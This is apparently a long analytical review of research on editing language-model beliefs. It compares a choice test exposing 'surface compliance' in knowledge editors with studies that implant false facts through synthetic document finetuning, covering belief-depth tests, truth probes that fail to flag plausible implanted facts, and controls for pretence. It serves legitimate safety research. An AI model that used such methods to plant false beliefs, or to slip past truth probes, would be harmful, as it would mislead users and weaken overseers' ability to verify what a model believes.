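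In the two-option mode, the model must choose one of two answers. The three-option mode adds "I am uncertain / not sure" as option C, which the prompt reserves for cases where the model is truly uncertain. Gu and colleagues use the first mode to find out which answer dominates and the second to measure how often the model chooses not to decide. Both modes use the edited question in its original wording. The test took 0.88 minutes in their setup, about half as long as free generation.

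They ran it on 1,000 questions from ZsRE, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and again with Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To establish the original answers, they asked the unedited model each question and had it write short passages supporting its answer. They then showed the model those passages and repeated the question. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, reasoning that the model had no firm belief to begin with. Xie and colleagues had used the same check on eight models. On one set of questions about people, places and works, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed.

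Language models often favour a particular option letter or position regardless of the answer it holds. Gu and colleagues therefore tried three wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers on the unedited Llama model. With two options, it chose the target 40.7% of the time when the target came first and 38.4% when the original answer did. With three options, the figures were 50.0% and 51.3%. Order made little difference, and the standard deviation across wordings was between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points. Gu and colleagues report no such check for the edited models, where editing might have introduced a new preference.

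Adding the "uncertain" option mattered more, raising the target's share by about ten points, although one would expect an extra option to take answers from the other two. Either its presence changed how the model chose between the names, or the percentages leave out the uncertain replies. Gu and colleagues don't explain which.

### Writing an answer without choosing it

An edit shows surface compliance when the model writes the target answer in free generation, scored by exact match, but does not select it in the choice test. Gu and colleagues use "surface failure" for the reverse, when the model selects the target answer but does not write it. Surface failure needn't involve anything strange about belief, because a model that writes "J. R. Hind" fails exact match but may still select "John Russell Hind" from a list.

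The efficacy scores already vary a good deal with the method of grading:

| Efficacy (Gu and colleagues) | Llama, teacher forcing | Llama, free generation | Llama, judge model | Qwen, teacher forcing | Qwen, free generation | Qwen, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.74% | 18.10% | 34.00% | 41.92% | 13.15% | 22.89% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 84.40% | 90.63% | 63.98% | 53.73% |
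| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 58.90% | 86.03% | 42.86% | 41.22% |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 56.60% | 74.20% | 23.29% | 31.33% |

On Llama, the three editors score within seven points of one another under teacher forcing. The gap widens in free generation, where UltraEdit's score drops by 31 points. Paraphrasing the questions lowers the free-generation scores further, to 67.8% for AlphaEdit, 64.8% for RLEdit and 49.2% for UltraEdit. After editing with UltraEdit, Qwen gives the target answer to fewer than one in four edited questions, so most of these edits fail before anyone gives the model a choice.

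RLEdit's score on Llama falls from 72.5% under exact match to 58.9% under the judge model. A judge accepts more wordings than exact match does, so it should give a higher score if both grade the same text. The judge probably graded different text. Gu and colleagues took the judge's setup from Yang and colleagues' realistic grading, which fails a model that begins with the correct answer but then spoils it by generating more text.

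The unedited model's score of 18.1% in free generation is also odd. It should be near zero, because Gu and colleagues built the set so that the original answer always differs from the target. The model presumably changes its answer when the prompt changes slightly, even though every question passed the check for a firm belief.

Gu and colleagues compare generation with choice by averaging each editor's three efficacy scores and setting the result beside the share of questions on which the model picks the target answer. The averages below are computed from their scores. The choice rates are for Llama after one round of 1,000 edits, with no added passage.

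| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average of three efficacy scores | Picks the target answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 32.6% | 33.7% | −1.1 points |
| AlphaEdit | 86.2% | 79.4% | 6.8 points |
| RLEdit | 75.0% | 41.9% | 33.1 points |
| UltraEdit | 68.3% | 37.3% | 31.0 points |

RLEdit and UltraEdit more than double the unedited model's average efficacy but barely change its choices. UltraEdit's 3.6-point rise is not much larger than the variation Gu and colleagues found when they reworded the prompt. They conclude that existing evaluations severely overestimate what editing achieves. But they accept AlphaEdit's first round of edits as a real change to the model's memory. They therefore claim that high scores can hide surface compliance, and that two of three popular editors show it on a large scale.

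The result is somewhat more credible because the same people led the work on UltraEdit, an editor that nearly fails the test. A year earlier, in *UltraEdit*, Gu and colleagues had reported an efficacy of 90.1% after 20,000 ZsRE edits to this same Llama model and presented the method as ready for lifelong use.

The two rates in the comparison only set limits on how often surface compliance occurs. Suppose both cover the same 1,000 edits. RLEdit's model wrote the target answer on 725 of them and chose it on 419, so it wrote the target without choosing it on at least 306. For UltraEdit the minimum is 212. For AlphaEdit the minimum is zero and the maximum is 206, because its model chose the target on all but 206 questions. The unedited model wrote the target on 181 questions and chose it on 337, so on at least 156 it showed surface failure, choosing the target without writing it.

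That calculation depends on which questions the choice rates cover, and Gu and colleagues describe this confusingly. They write in their appendix that every experiment which doesn't separate surface compliance from surface failure uses only cases of surface failure. By definition the model picks the target answer in all of those cases, so the rates would all be 100%. Perhaps they use "surface failure" more loosely there, for any question on which the model failed to write the target. In that case the low choice rates would describe edits that had already failed in free generation, and would not be evidence of a gap between writing and choosing. But in the caption of their figure on added passages, they refer to the opposite group, the cases of surface compliance. They have published their code, so other researchers can check which cases they used.

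The text and the table also conflict on the two weaker editors. According to the text, a model edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit picks the target answer even less often than the unedited model and replies "uncertain" much more often. In the table, both edited models pick the target more often than the unedited model, by 8.2 and 3.6 points. The text may describe the three-option mode, which would explain the mismatch, but Gu and colleagues don't state which mode the table uses. In either case, the two editors changed the model's choices very little. For Qwen, Gu and colleagues show the choice rates only in a bar chart, without numbers.

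### Why a large change in probability is not enough

One might hope to settle the matter without a multiple-choice question, by comparing the probabilities that the edited model gives to the two answers. Gu and colleagues do this with a quantity they call the likelihood margin:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\theta'}(f_\theta(x) \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is the target answer and $f_\theta(x)$ is the original one, both scored by the edited model. At zero the two are equally probable, and a positive margin favours the target. A second margin, $\Delta_{\text{equiv}}$, makes the same comparison after a paraphrase of the question. For unrelated questions there is no new answer to compare, so the third quantity measures how far the edit has moved the probability of the model's own earlier answer $a_u$, in either direction:

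$$\Delta_{\text{unrel}} = \left|\,\log \frac{P_{\theta'}(a_u \mid x_u)}{P_{\theta}(a_u \mid x_u)}\,\right|.$$

| Average margin (Gu and colleagues) | Llama, edited question | Llama, paraphrase | Llama, unrelated | Qwen, edited question | Qwen, paraphrase | Qwen, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 10.94 | 6.32 | 3.41 | 4.32 | 14.48 |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 6.65 | 4.71 | 3.39 | 2.95 | 4.74 |
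| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 0.99 | 2.46 | −7.28 | −7.69 | 11.40 |

If these margins are in natural logarithms, a margin of 8.17 means the target is about 3,500 times as probable as the original answer, and a margin of 14.40 means it is about 1.8 million times as probable. RLEdit, the paper's main example, gives the target a very large advantage by this measure, yet the edited model picks the target on only 41.9% of the questions.

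Gu and colleagues conclude that a margin measures a local shift in probability. It shows which answer is more probable directly after the question, in the format the editor worked on, but not whether that answer remains more probable in another prompt. They cite earlier findings that changing the surrounding text can bring back the original answer after an edit. In their view, a model has integrated a new fact only if it selects the new answer over the original when both are present.

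The RLEdit result supports this view up to a point. The average margin of 8.17 probably doesn't come mainly from some edits with enormous margins offsetting others where the old answer still leads, because the model writes the target answer on 72.5% of the questions and could hardly do that if the old answer led on most of them. But the argument depends on how often the model picks the original answer on the edits with large margins, and the paper doesn't report this.

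Margins can also show, without a choice test, that many edits failed. UltraEdit scores 74.2% on Qwen under teacher forcing, but its average margin there is −7.28, so the original answer is typically still more than a thousand times as probable as the target.

Gu and colleagues read AlphaEdit's figure of 6.32 for unrelated questions on Llama as a sign of serious collateral damage. It means that the probability of an answer the edits should have left alone rose or fell by a factor of about 550. The effect on the answers themselves was smaller, which is possible because an answer's probability can change greatly without another answer overtaking it. The judge model accepted 42.1% of answers to unrelated questions after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 44.4% for the unedited model. Under exact match, the figures were 12.4% and 16.2%.

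### Adding a passage to the prompt

People often use language models with documents in the prompt, such as search results that a program pastes in. Gu and colleagues tested how such documents affect an edited answer. For each of their 1,000 questions, they prepared four kinds of passage to insert in the prompt as background information, each about 60 words long.

The first kind of passage supports the original answer. The unedited model wrote these passages when Gu and colleagues asked it to recall background facts, and the researchers also used them to check whether its belief was firm. One is the account of 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope.

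They told a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write passages supporting the target answer as if from memory, without inventing sources. The passage for 14 Irene describes Hind's work at a private observatory in London. The same model also wrote a third set of passages, which support the false alternative in the dataset. In one of these, Karl Ludwig Harding finds the asteroid during a systematic survey.

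The remaining passages have nothing to do with the question. Gu and colleagues drew five random facts from UltraEditBench, a collection of about two million editing examples they had built from Wikidata. DeepSeek-V3.2 expanded each fact into a passage without using any word from a list connected with the question. The researchers then used a program to measure how similar in meaning each passage was to the others prepared for that question, and kept the three least similar. One passage for the question about 14 Irene describes a country house in the Scottish Borders.

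They then ran a classifier that judges whether one text logically implies another. A passage supporting an answer had to imply that answer, and an irrelevant passage had to be logically unrelated to the target. They checked 100 of the classifier's decisions by hand and found 98% correct.

| Picks the target answer, first round (Gu and colleagues) | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
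|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Passage supports the original answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Passage supports the target answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated passage | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Passage supports a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

Gu and colleagues take these results to show that editing makes a model more sensitive to its prompt, whether or not the edit worked. They suggest that current editing methods mostly weaken the original answer without precisely overwriting it, so a passage supporting either the original or the new answer can determine which one the model gives.

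Some sensitivity is normal, however. Xie and colleagues found that unedited models readily adopt the answer in a single coherent passage that contradicts their own, though they tend to keep their own answer when the prompt also contains a passage that agrees with it. The unedited Llama model here behaves the same way. One supporting passage takes it from 33.7% to 88.5%. The test is therefore whether edited models move further than unedited ones.

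With passages that support the original answer, the unedited model's rate falls by 19.7 points, UltraEdit's by 22.8, RLEdit's by 26.0 and AlphaEdit's by 73.5. The first three each lose about 60% of their initial rate, while AlphaEdit loses 93% and ends at 5.9%, below the unedited model. This is perhaps the most surprising result in the experiment, because AlphaEdit is the only editor that Gu and colleagues credit with changing the model's memory, yet the model it produced goes back to the old answer more readily than the unedited model does.

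In Gu and colleagues' table, passages that support the target answer raise the unedited model's rate by 54.8 points, compared with 51.6 for UltraEdit, 47.2 for RLEdit and 14.1 for AlphaEdit. This contradicts their statement that the edited models' rates rise more sharply. The edited models start higher and have less room to rise, but even allowing for that, none of them closes a larger share of the remaining distance to 100% than the unedited model does. The statement may be true for cases of surface compliance, since the figure it refers to covers only those. For the whole set, the evidence that editing increases sensitivity comes only from passages that point away from the target answer, and mostly from AlphaEdit.

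Adding an unrelated passage, a few lines about a Scottish house, roughly halves the rate at which the unedited model picks the target answer, from 33.7% to 17.6%. AlphaEdit's model drops by only ten points, to 69.4%, and Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that a successful edit protects a model against distraction. They place RLEdit and UltraEdit slightly below the unedited model and call them easily distracted. In the table, the two are again slightly above it, although their rates fall by 20.0 and 17.3 points, compared with 16.1 for the unedited model. These small differences give little support for a contrast between the unedited model and the two weaker editors. Gu and colleagues also report that the gap between the edited models and the unedited one widens as they add a second and a third unrelated passage.

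Passages that support a third answer lower AlphaEdit's rate from 79.4% to 53.6%, and lower the other methods' rates by less. As Gu and colleagues add more of these passages, the edited models behave more like the unedited one, and in the three-option mode they choose "uncertain" much more often. The paper describes this as "cognitive deadlock", in which the conflict between the weights and the prompt overwhelms the model and it stops giving the target answer.

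A simpler explanation is that the model accepted the passage, as Xie and colleagues would lead us to expect. The choice test always offers the original answer and the target answer, with or without "uncertain". If the model has accepted a passage about Harding, the only names it can choose are Aubert and Hind. "Uncertain" is then the most sensible reply in the three-option mode, and in the two-option mode the model has to name someone the passage has just ruled out. Adding Harding as an option would separate the two explanations.

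### General abilities after thousands of edits

A thousand edits is few for editors whose designers advertise tens of thousands or more, so Gu and colleagues also tracked the edited models from 4,000 to 20,000 edits on eight tests of general ability. These include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

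The results appear as curves without printed values, so only the broad pattern is clear. AlphaEdit's performance gets worse as edits accumulate. The MMLU chart's scale runs from about 30% to 60% and the NLI chart's from about 50% to 70%, which gives a rough idea of how far a curve can fall.

*UltraEdit*, an earlier paper, describes the same kind of experiment more fully, on four of the tests and also with 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama. Gu and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit and plain finetuning degraded the model on all four. RLEdit did notable damage on NLI but was more stable elsewhere. UltraEdit kept performance close to the unedited model's throughout and improved it on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. They credit this gain to the running rescaling that UltraEdit applies to its updates, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

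On Llama, the editors that change the model's choices more also do more damage. Drift on unrelated questions follows the same order, at 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. Three editors are too few to establish that replacing a belief requires a bigger disturbance than teaching a model to write a name. The pattern also fails on Qwen, where UltraEdit disturbs unrelated answers more than twice as much as RLEdit does but installs fewer of its target answers.

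In these experiments the editors also changed different parts of the network. AlphaEdit changed the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed input matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. AlphaEdit may do better on the choice test because it makes larger changes, makes them earlier in the network, or computes them differently. Gu and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time. When they continued editing the same 1,000 facts for two more rounds, even AlphaEdit's choice rate fell well below 79.4%.

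## The view that belief has depth and must also show inside the model

Gu and colleagues' choice test gives a yes-or-no result for each edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, treat belief as a matter of degree. They measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The model should use a deeply held fact when reasoning about related things (generality) and keep it after reflection and argument (robustness). Its internal representation of the fact should also resemble that of facts learned in the ordinary way.

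A defender of the behavioural view could accept generality and robustness as criteria, because both only call for harder tests of behaviour. The internal representation criterion also requires evidence from inside the model. Slocum and colleagues argue that training might make a model act as if a statement were true without making it believe the statement, and that the model would then probably represent the statement differently from a known truth.

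The study grew out of AI safety research, where it can be useful for a model to believe something false, for instance to see how it behaves when it doesn't believe anyone is testing it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described SDF in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues adopted their method and several of their tests. The task is roughly the reverse of correcting "Aubert" to "John Russell Hind", because the edit usually has to replace a true belief, sometimes a very well-founded one, with a falsehood.

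### Twenty-four facts and three methods

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 facts to implant and sorted them by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposes them.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (contradicts basic knowledge) | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
| Subtle (a technical falsehood) | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
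| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 (they voted to keep them) |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. For events after that date, an edit has no existing knowledge to replace. One of the five, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, did happen, but that makes no difference if the model's training text has no record of it.

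Each fact comes with a longer story about a world where it is true. The cake story also includes advice to use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The Kansas story includes a vote of 52% to 48%, high turnout in rural counties and an abortion ban that took effect immediately.

In the main experiments, the researchers tried to implant these stories in Llama 3.3 70B. The first method was prompting. Anthropic's model Claude wrote many system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) asserting the false story, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on one of their tests. The second method was AlphaEdit, for which they had to split each story into single-sentence claims.

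The third was SDF, in which a language model wrote 40,000 documents for each fact, averaging about 500 tokens, and revised them once. Llama was then trained on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Writing 20 million tokens about one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. At those prices, writing documents for Gu and colleagues' thousand questions would cost $16,000 to $80,000.

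The web texts are included because a model trained only on cake temperatures starts to mention them in unrelated contexts. Slocum and colleagues also began every synthetic document with a short tag that the model read but was not trained to predict. The model can then learn to associate the sudden change of subject with the tag, while still learning what the documents say.

### Using the fact without being asked for it

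To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks and questions in which the fact matters but nobody asks for it. A judge model classified each response as reflecting either the implanted story or the original belief.

Some of the questions are Fermi estimates, rough calculations that combine several guessed quantities. For the cake fact, one question asks for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Ovens that run at 450°F wear out sooner, so a model that believes the fact should allow for earlier replacement. Questions about causal implications ask for advice that the fact would change, such as which ovens a cookery school should buy. Downstream tasks are practical jobs, which for cakes might include correcting a faulty recipe.

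The prompted models and the SDF models used the implanted facts in this kind of reasoning, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. One of the subtle facts is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match the Fibonacci sequence, which an invented Dr. Elena Marconi discovers in the story. When asked to improve a failing trading program, the SDF model based its plan on her research. The AlphaEdit model designed a generic alert system that used Fibonacci price levels, as many real traders do, but mentioned nothing from the story.

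The Fermi transcripts for the same fact show a weakness in this test. Asked to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model answered $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. Slocum and colleagues present the prompted model as using the fact, and it does mention the Fibonacci effect when explaining why such programmes are popular. But its estimate is almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's, which ignored the effect. The researchers instruct the judge to look for specific details from the false story, so a response can pass by mentioning the fact even when the fact doesn't alter the calculation.

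That would be a serious problem if SDF worked mainly by making models talk about a subject. It partly does so when training leaves out the tag and the web texts. For example, a model that had learned a false story about excellent trial results for the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in a healthcare policy career. Adding the tag and the web texts made such mentions considerably less common, but the models did about as well on the belief tests. Most of the measured generality therefore probably doesn't come from a habit of mentioning the fact.

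In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of one story, while the most varied set presented the fact in many kinds of text written for many purposes. Models trained on either set did about equally well on direct questions, but variety helped a great deal on tests that required the model to use the fact. Efficacy and generalization both rely on direct questions, so two edited models could score the same on both measures and still differ widely in what they do with the fact.

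### Challenging the model

In the simplest robustness test, a system prompt tells the model that it has just been finetuned on something false and asks it to answer "according to what you actually believe". Slocum and colleagues then ask about the implanted fact. In the Kansas example, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly reported that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model repeated the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

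Another test shows the model a passage containing the false claim, attributes it to a different model that holds false beliefs, and asks for a correction. The prompted model identified the error immediately. The SDF model flagged the detail about the abortion ban as possibly wrong, then argued against its own objection and repeated the false result as its final answer. The test was much more effective against egregious false claims, such as the one about cakes, which SDF models often identified as false when asked to criticise a text containing them.

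Slocum and colleagues also had a second model argue against the fact in a four-turn debate. SDF models mostly kept to their position, while prompted models gave way much more often. In the Kansas debate, the opponent never says outright that voters rejected the amendment. It argues mainly that supporters who had promised "reasonable restrictions" were unlikely to have brought in a six-week ban at once, and it suggests in passing that the true outcome may have been different. The prompted model apologises and admits that its account has problems, but never gives the true result. Its retreat shows that it was not committed to the story, but reveals little about what it takes the truth to be.

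The belief did weaken when the model saw stronger evidence. In one experiment the SDF model appeared to run a web search, which returned a detailed true account, and it then gave up the false fact much more often. But false search results misled the unedited model about as badly, and Gu and colleagues' unedited model was similarly easy to sway with a single passage. Language models normally give way to contrary text like this, so a test of belief depth should count it against an edit only if the edited model yields more readily than an unedited one would.

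Longer reasoning did almost nothing to expose the false facts. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. In one transcript about cakes, the model notes that 350°F is common advice, considers both that and the implanted 450°F, and settles on 450°F.

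This result is weaker evidence of depth than it looks. Whether a model began its reasoning with the false fact or the true one, it switched to the other in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their own beliefs. If so, almost any belief, even a shallow one, would survive longer reasoning.

### Belief or pretence

*Believe It or Not* includes a control for pretence, in which the researchers told an unedited model to act as if the false story were true. The pretending model did well on direct and two-option multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse than the SDF model when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped subtle falsehoods and false past events more often when repeating them would have caused real harm.

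The harm test is only a partial safeguard because models don't reliably refuse to role-play harmful beliefs, as *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out. The control in *Believe It or Not* is also limited, because the pretending model was following an instruction in its prompt, and a pretence trained into the weights with 20 million tokens might be harder to dislodge.

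Slocum and colleagues also finetuned a model on conversations in which a system prompt gave the false story, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer showed the belief, so the training had taught it to pretend only when instructed. Ordinary SDF models show the belief without any instruction, which suggests that they learned something other than pretending on instruction, though they could still be playing a role by default.

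Inspecting the model's activations might help to settle this, but *Believe It or Not* can't calibrate such tests by itself. That would require a model known to hold an implanted belief, and nobody has one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model believes something.

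### What the truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of truth probe. The standard one is a logistic regression, which takes the hidden state $h(s)$ at the last token of a statement $s$ and returns a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h(s) + b)}}.$$

The researchers trained the weights $w$ and $b$ on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, none of them implanted. They made the statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts companies, artists, plants and other entities into 14 categories. For example, putting the entry for a Colombian airline in the category "Company" makes a true statement, and putting it in another category makes a false one. They took the hidden states from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B and checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements.

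They then applied the probe to 40 two-option questions about each fact. For the cake fact, one completed question gives the temperature as 450°F (call it $s_{\text{new}}$) and the other as 350°F ($s_{\text{old}}$). The fact counts as implanted on a question only if the probe gets both wrong, calling the false statement true and the true one false:

$$\text{implanted rate} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{p(s_{\text{new}}) > \tfrac12 \;\text{and}\; p(s_{\text{old}}) < \tfrac12\}\big].$$

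A probe that guessed at random would produce a rate of 25%. The requirement is strict, because a model that had come to represent everything as true would score zero.

SDF had high implanted rates in most domains, except for the most egregious facts. So did prompting, even though prompted models' answers changed easily under challenge. This is because a probe reads the hidden states the model computes for one particular input. When a system prompt asserts that cakes bake at 450°F, that sentence influences every hidden state after it, including the one the probe reads. The probe therefore shows what the model represents as true while the assertion is in its context. Like the answers, the representation changed with the context. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false finetuning to the prompt and ran the probe again, the implanted rate fell more for prompted models than for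 SDF models.

On its own, the standard probe would have grouped prompting with SDF. The challenges, which are behavioural tests, separated the two. This is a problem for the view that a case for belief needs internal evidence to be complete, at least if that evidence is a probe of this kind run in a single context. The results also depended on format. When the false claims appeared in chat replies instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe often classified them as true even in the unedited model, so high rates in that format are weak evidence about the effect of editing.

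The second, adversarial probe is a harder test. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe learns from implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it can use any general difference between them and the truth. The true implanted facts keep it from simply learning to recognise whatever came from synthetic documents.

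This probe caught most of the false facts but missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The researchers then removed the true implanted facts, which let the probe also use signs of synthetic training. It caught more of the earlier events but still missed two of them and all the later ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear feature reliably separates the most plausible SDF facts from genuine knowledge. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a probe trained on more topics might find one.

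If the probe classifies an implanted fact as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The researchers investigated what the probe was detecting by comparing it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components people can try to interpret. Some of the matching features responded to conspiracy theories or false geography, as one would hope. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and an SDF model asked whether it has any surprising beliefs often mentions the implanted fact. The probe may partly have detected that the fact was associated with surprise, which is different from the model regarding it as false.

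### Which facts remain shallow

SDF worked worst on false facts that the unedited model gave the lowest probability. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with two-option questions. On most of their tests, it explained about 60% of the variation between facts in how well SDF worked. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

Models given egregious facts were often inconsistent from one test to the next. A model could give the false answer to a direct question but reject the same claim when asked to criticise a text containing it. The clearest case is context comparison, a test in which the model sees the full true story and the full false story and has to reason about which is more likely. Neither prompting nor SDF did well on this test for egregious facts, even though the SDF models usually gave the implanted answer when questioned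 directly. It would be misleading to say simply that such a model believes cakes bake at 450°F, or that it doesn't, because its answer depends on how much contrary evidence it sees. A graded notion of belief describes this better than a single success rate does.

SDF models also did about as well on questions that offered a choice between the false answer and the true one as on open questions. Gu and colleagues found that RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed a model's choices in a similar two-option format. Changing a model's weights therefore doesn't inevitably produce surface compliance.

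By the adversarial probe, the most deeply implanted facts were recent events. For events after the cutoff, the model had no original answer to replace, so those results show only that SDF can teach something new, not that it can overwrite an existing belief. False versions of earlier events are a better test, and the probe detected two of five. Correcting a false belief about who discovered 14 Irene might well be easier than either, since the new answer is true and fits the rest of what a model has read, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test corrections of this kind.

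SDF also worked in some conditions where it arguably should not have. The researchers added a notice to every document saying that someone had made it up to get language models to believe something false. In another version, they listed exactly which claims were untrue. The model still came to believe the subtle facts and the false events almost as strongly as before, though its belief in the egregious facts weakened. When asked directly about such a document, the model could identify the notice and recognise that the contents were false. An agent that revised its beliefs rationally, in Hase and colleagues' sense, would have ignored the documents. A belief can therefore be deep by every measure in *Believe It or Not* even if the model had no good reason to adopt it.

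### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit did very badly in these experiments, possibly because the task did not suit it. It was designed to change single associations, such as the city that follows "The capital of France is", but Slocum and colleagues applied it to stories. They split each story into clauses, made each clause a separate sentence, and rewrote each sentence as a subject, an original object and a target object. One of the sentences stated that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment had passed by a surprisingly narrow margin of 52% to 48%.

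AlphaEdit is poorly suited to sentences like that because its key for an edit carries information about all the words up to the end of the subject. A long subject ties the edit to that exact phrase, but shortening it to "the amendment" leaves unclear which amendment is meant. The researchers tried many ways of writing the sentences and found no good compromise. Giving AlphaEdit several rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results either.

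Slocum and colleagues' appendix describes AlphaEdit as updating the first matrix of a feed-forward block in one chosen layer. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it changed the second matrix, in five layers. The description may be a mistake, but if it matches the code, Slocum and colleagues tested an unusual version of AlphaEdit. They also developed their SDF procedure by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, then compared it with AlphaEdit on the same model family and size. SDF did about 20 points worse on some tests with other model families. The results also favoured a technique that some of the study's authors had helped to develop.

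The result therefore supports the claim that AlphaEdit can't install a story clause by clause, but not that mechanistic editing fails in general. It is still unclear whether AlphaEdit gives depth to a one-line fact. Gu and colleagues found that their model chose the target answer on 79.4% of such facts, but they didn't test whether it could reason from them. Similar editors scored low on Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits, which suggests that AlphaEdit would struggle with the consequences of one-line facts too.

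The difference between the methods may come more from the text the model is given than from how its weights change. Slocum and colleagues ran SDF with updates restricted to rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix and the kind ROME makes to a single matrix. The belief was weak after one pass through the documents but strong after ten. When SDF used only paraphrases of a fact, the model learned to answer questions about the fact but not to use it, which resembles the result of the standard editors. A fair comparison would implant the same one-line facts with both methods, and would also give AlphaEdit sentences that state some of the facts' consequences.

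### The same tests with the fact in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied the same behavioural tests to a method that lies between prompting and SDF. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the document's fact. They then used the model as an ordinary chatbot, with a fact that was not in the training data in the same place in the prompt. On simple questions, the model treated the new fact as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model did so 9% of the time.

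They compared this model with 25 others, each of which had learned one fact through SDF. On Fermi estimates and causal questions, the new method came close to SDF except for events after the cutoff. SDF did better in every class of fact on questions that assumed the true fact, and it also held up better when a user pushed back. The results for generality and robustness therefore differed, as they had with prompting, even though the model and method were different, and an evaluator who tested only one of the two would have missed the difference.

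To reduce the remaining mentions of the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. Its scores rose further, matching SDF on some tests. They warn that these scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on one of the measures of belief depth. They also looked inside the model with a method called the Jacobian lens and found no sign that it internally represented the stated facts as false.

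SDF caused damage that the standard benchmarks did not detect. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether entities were real or fictional. Some were real, some were well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and some were names the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. The models trained by SDF on a single fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained on thousands of facts kept most of it. All the models scored about the same as the original on MMLU and two other tests of general ability.

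## Whether failing a choice test shows an unchanged belief

Suppose an edited model writes "John Russell Hind" when asked who discovered 14 Irene, then picks "Aubert" when given both names as options. Gu and colleagues infer that the edit never overwrote the old belief, but they observe only that the two outputs disagree. The choice test records only the letter of the chosen option and doesn't inspect the model's weights or activations. The inference holds only if that letter shows what the model believes and the written name doesn't.

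The same pair of outputs can also come from a model that has neither an intact belief in Aubert nor a settled belief in Hind. The edit may have weakened "Aubert" without establishing "Hind". The model may accept both names, or it may be undecided and fall back on the letter A.

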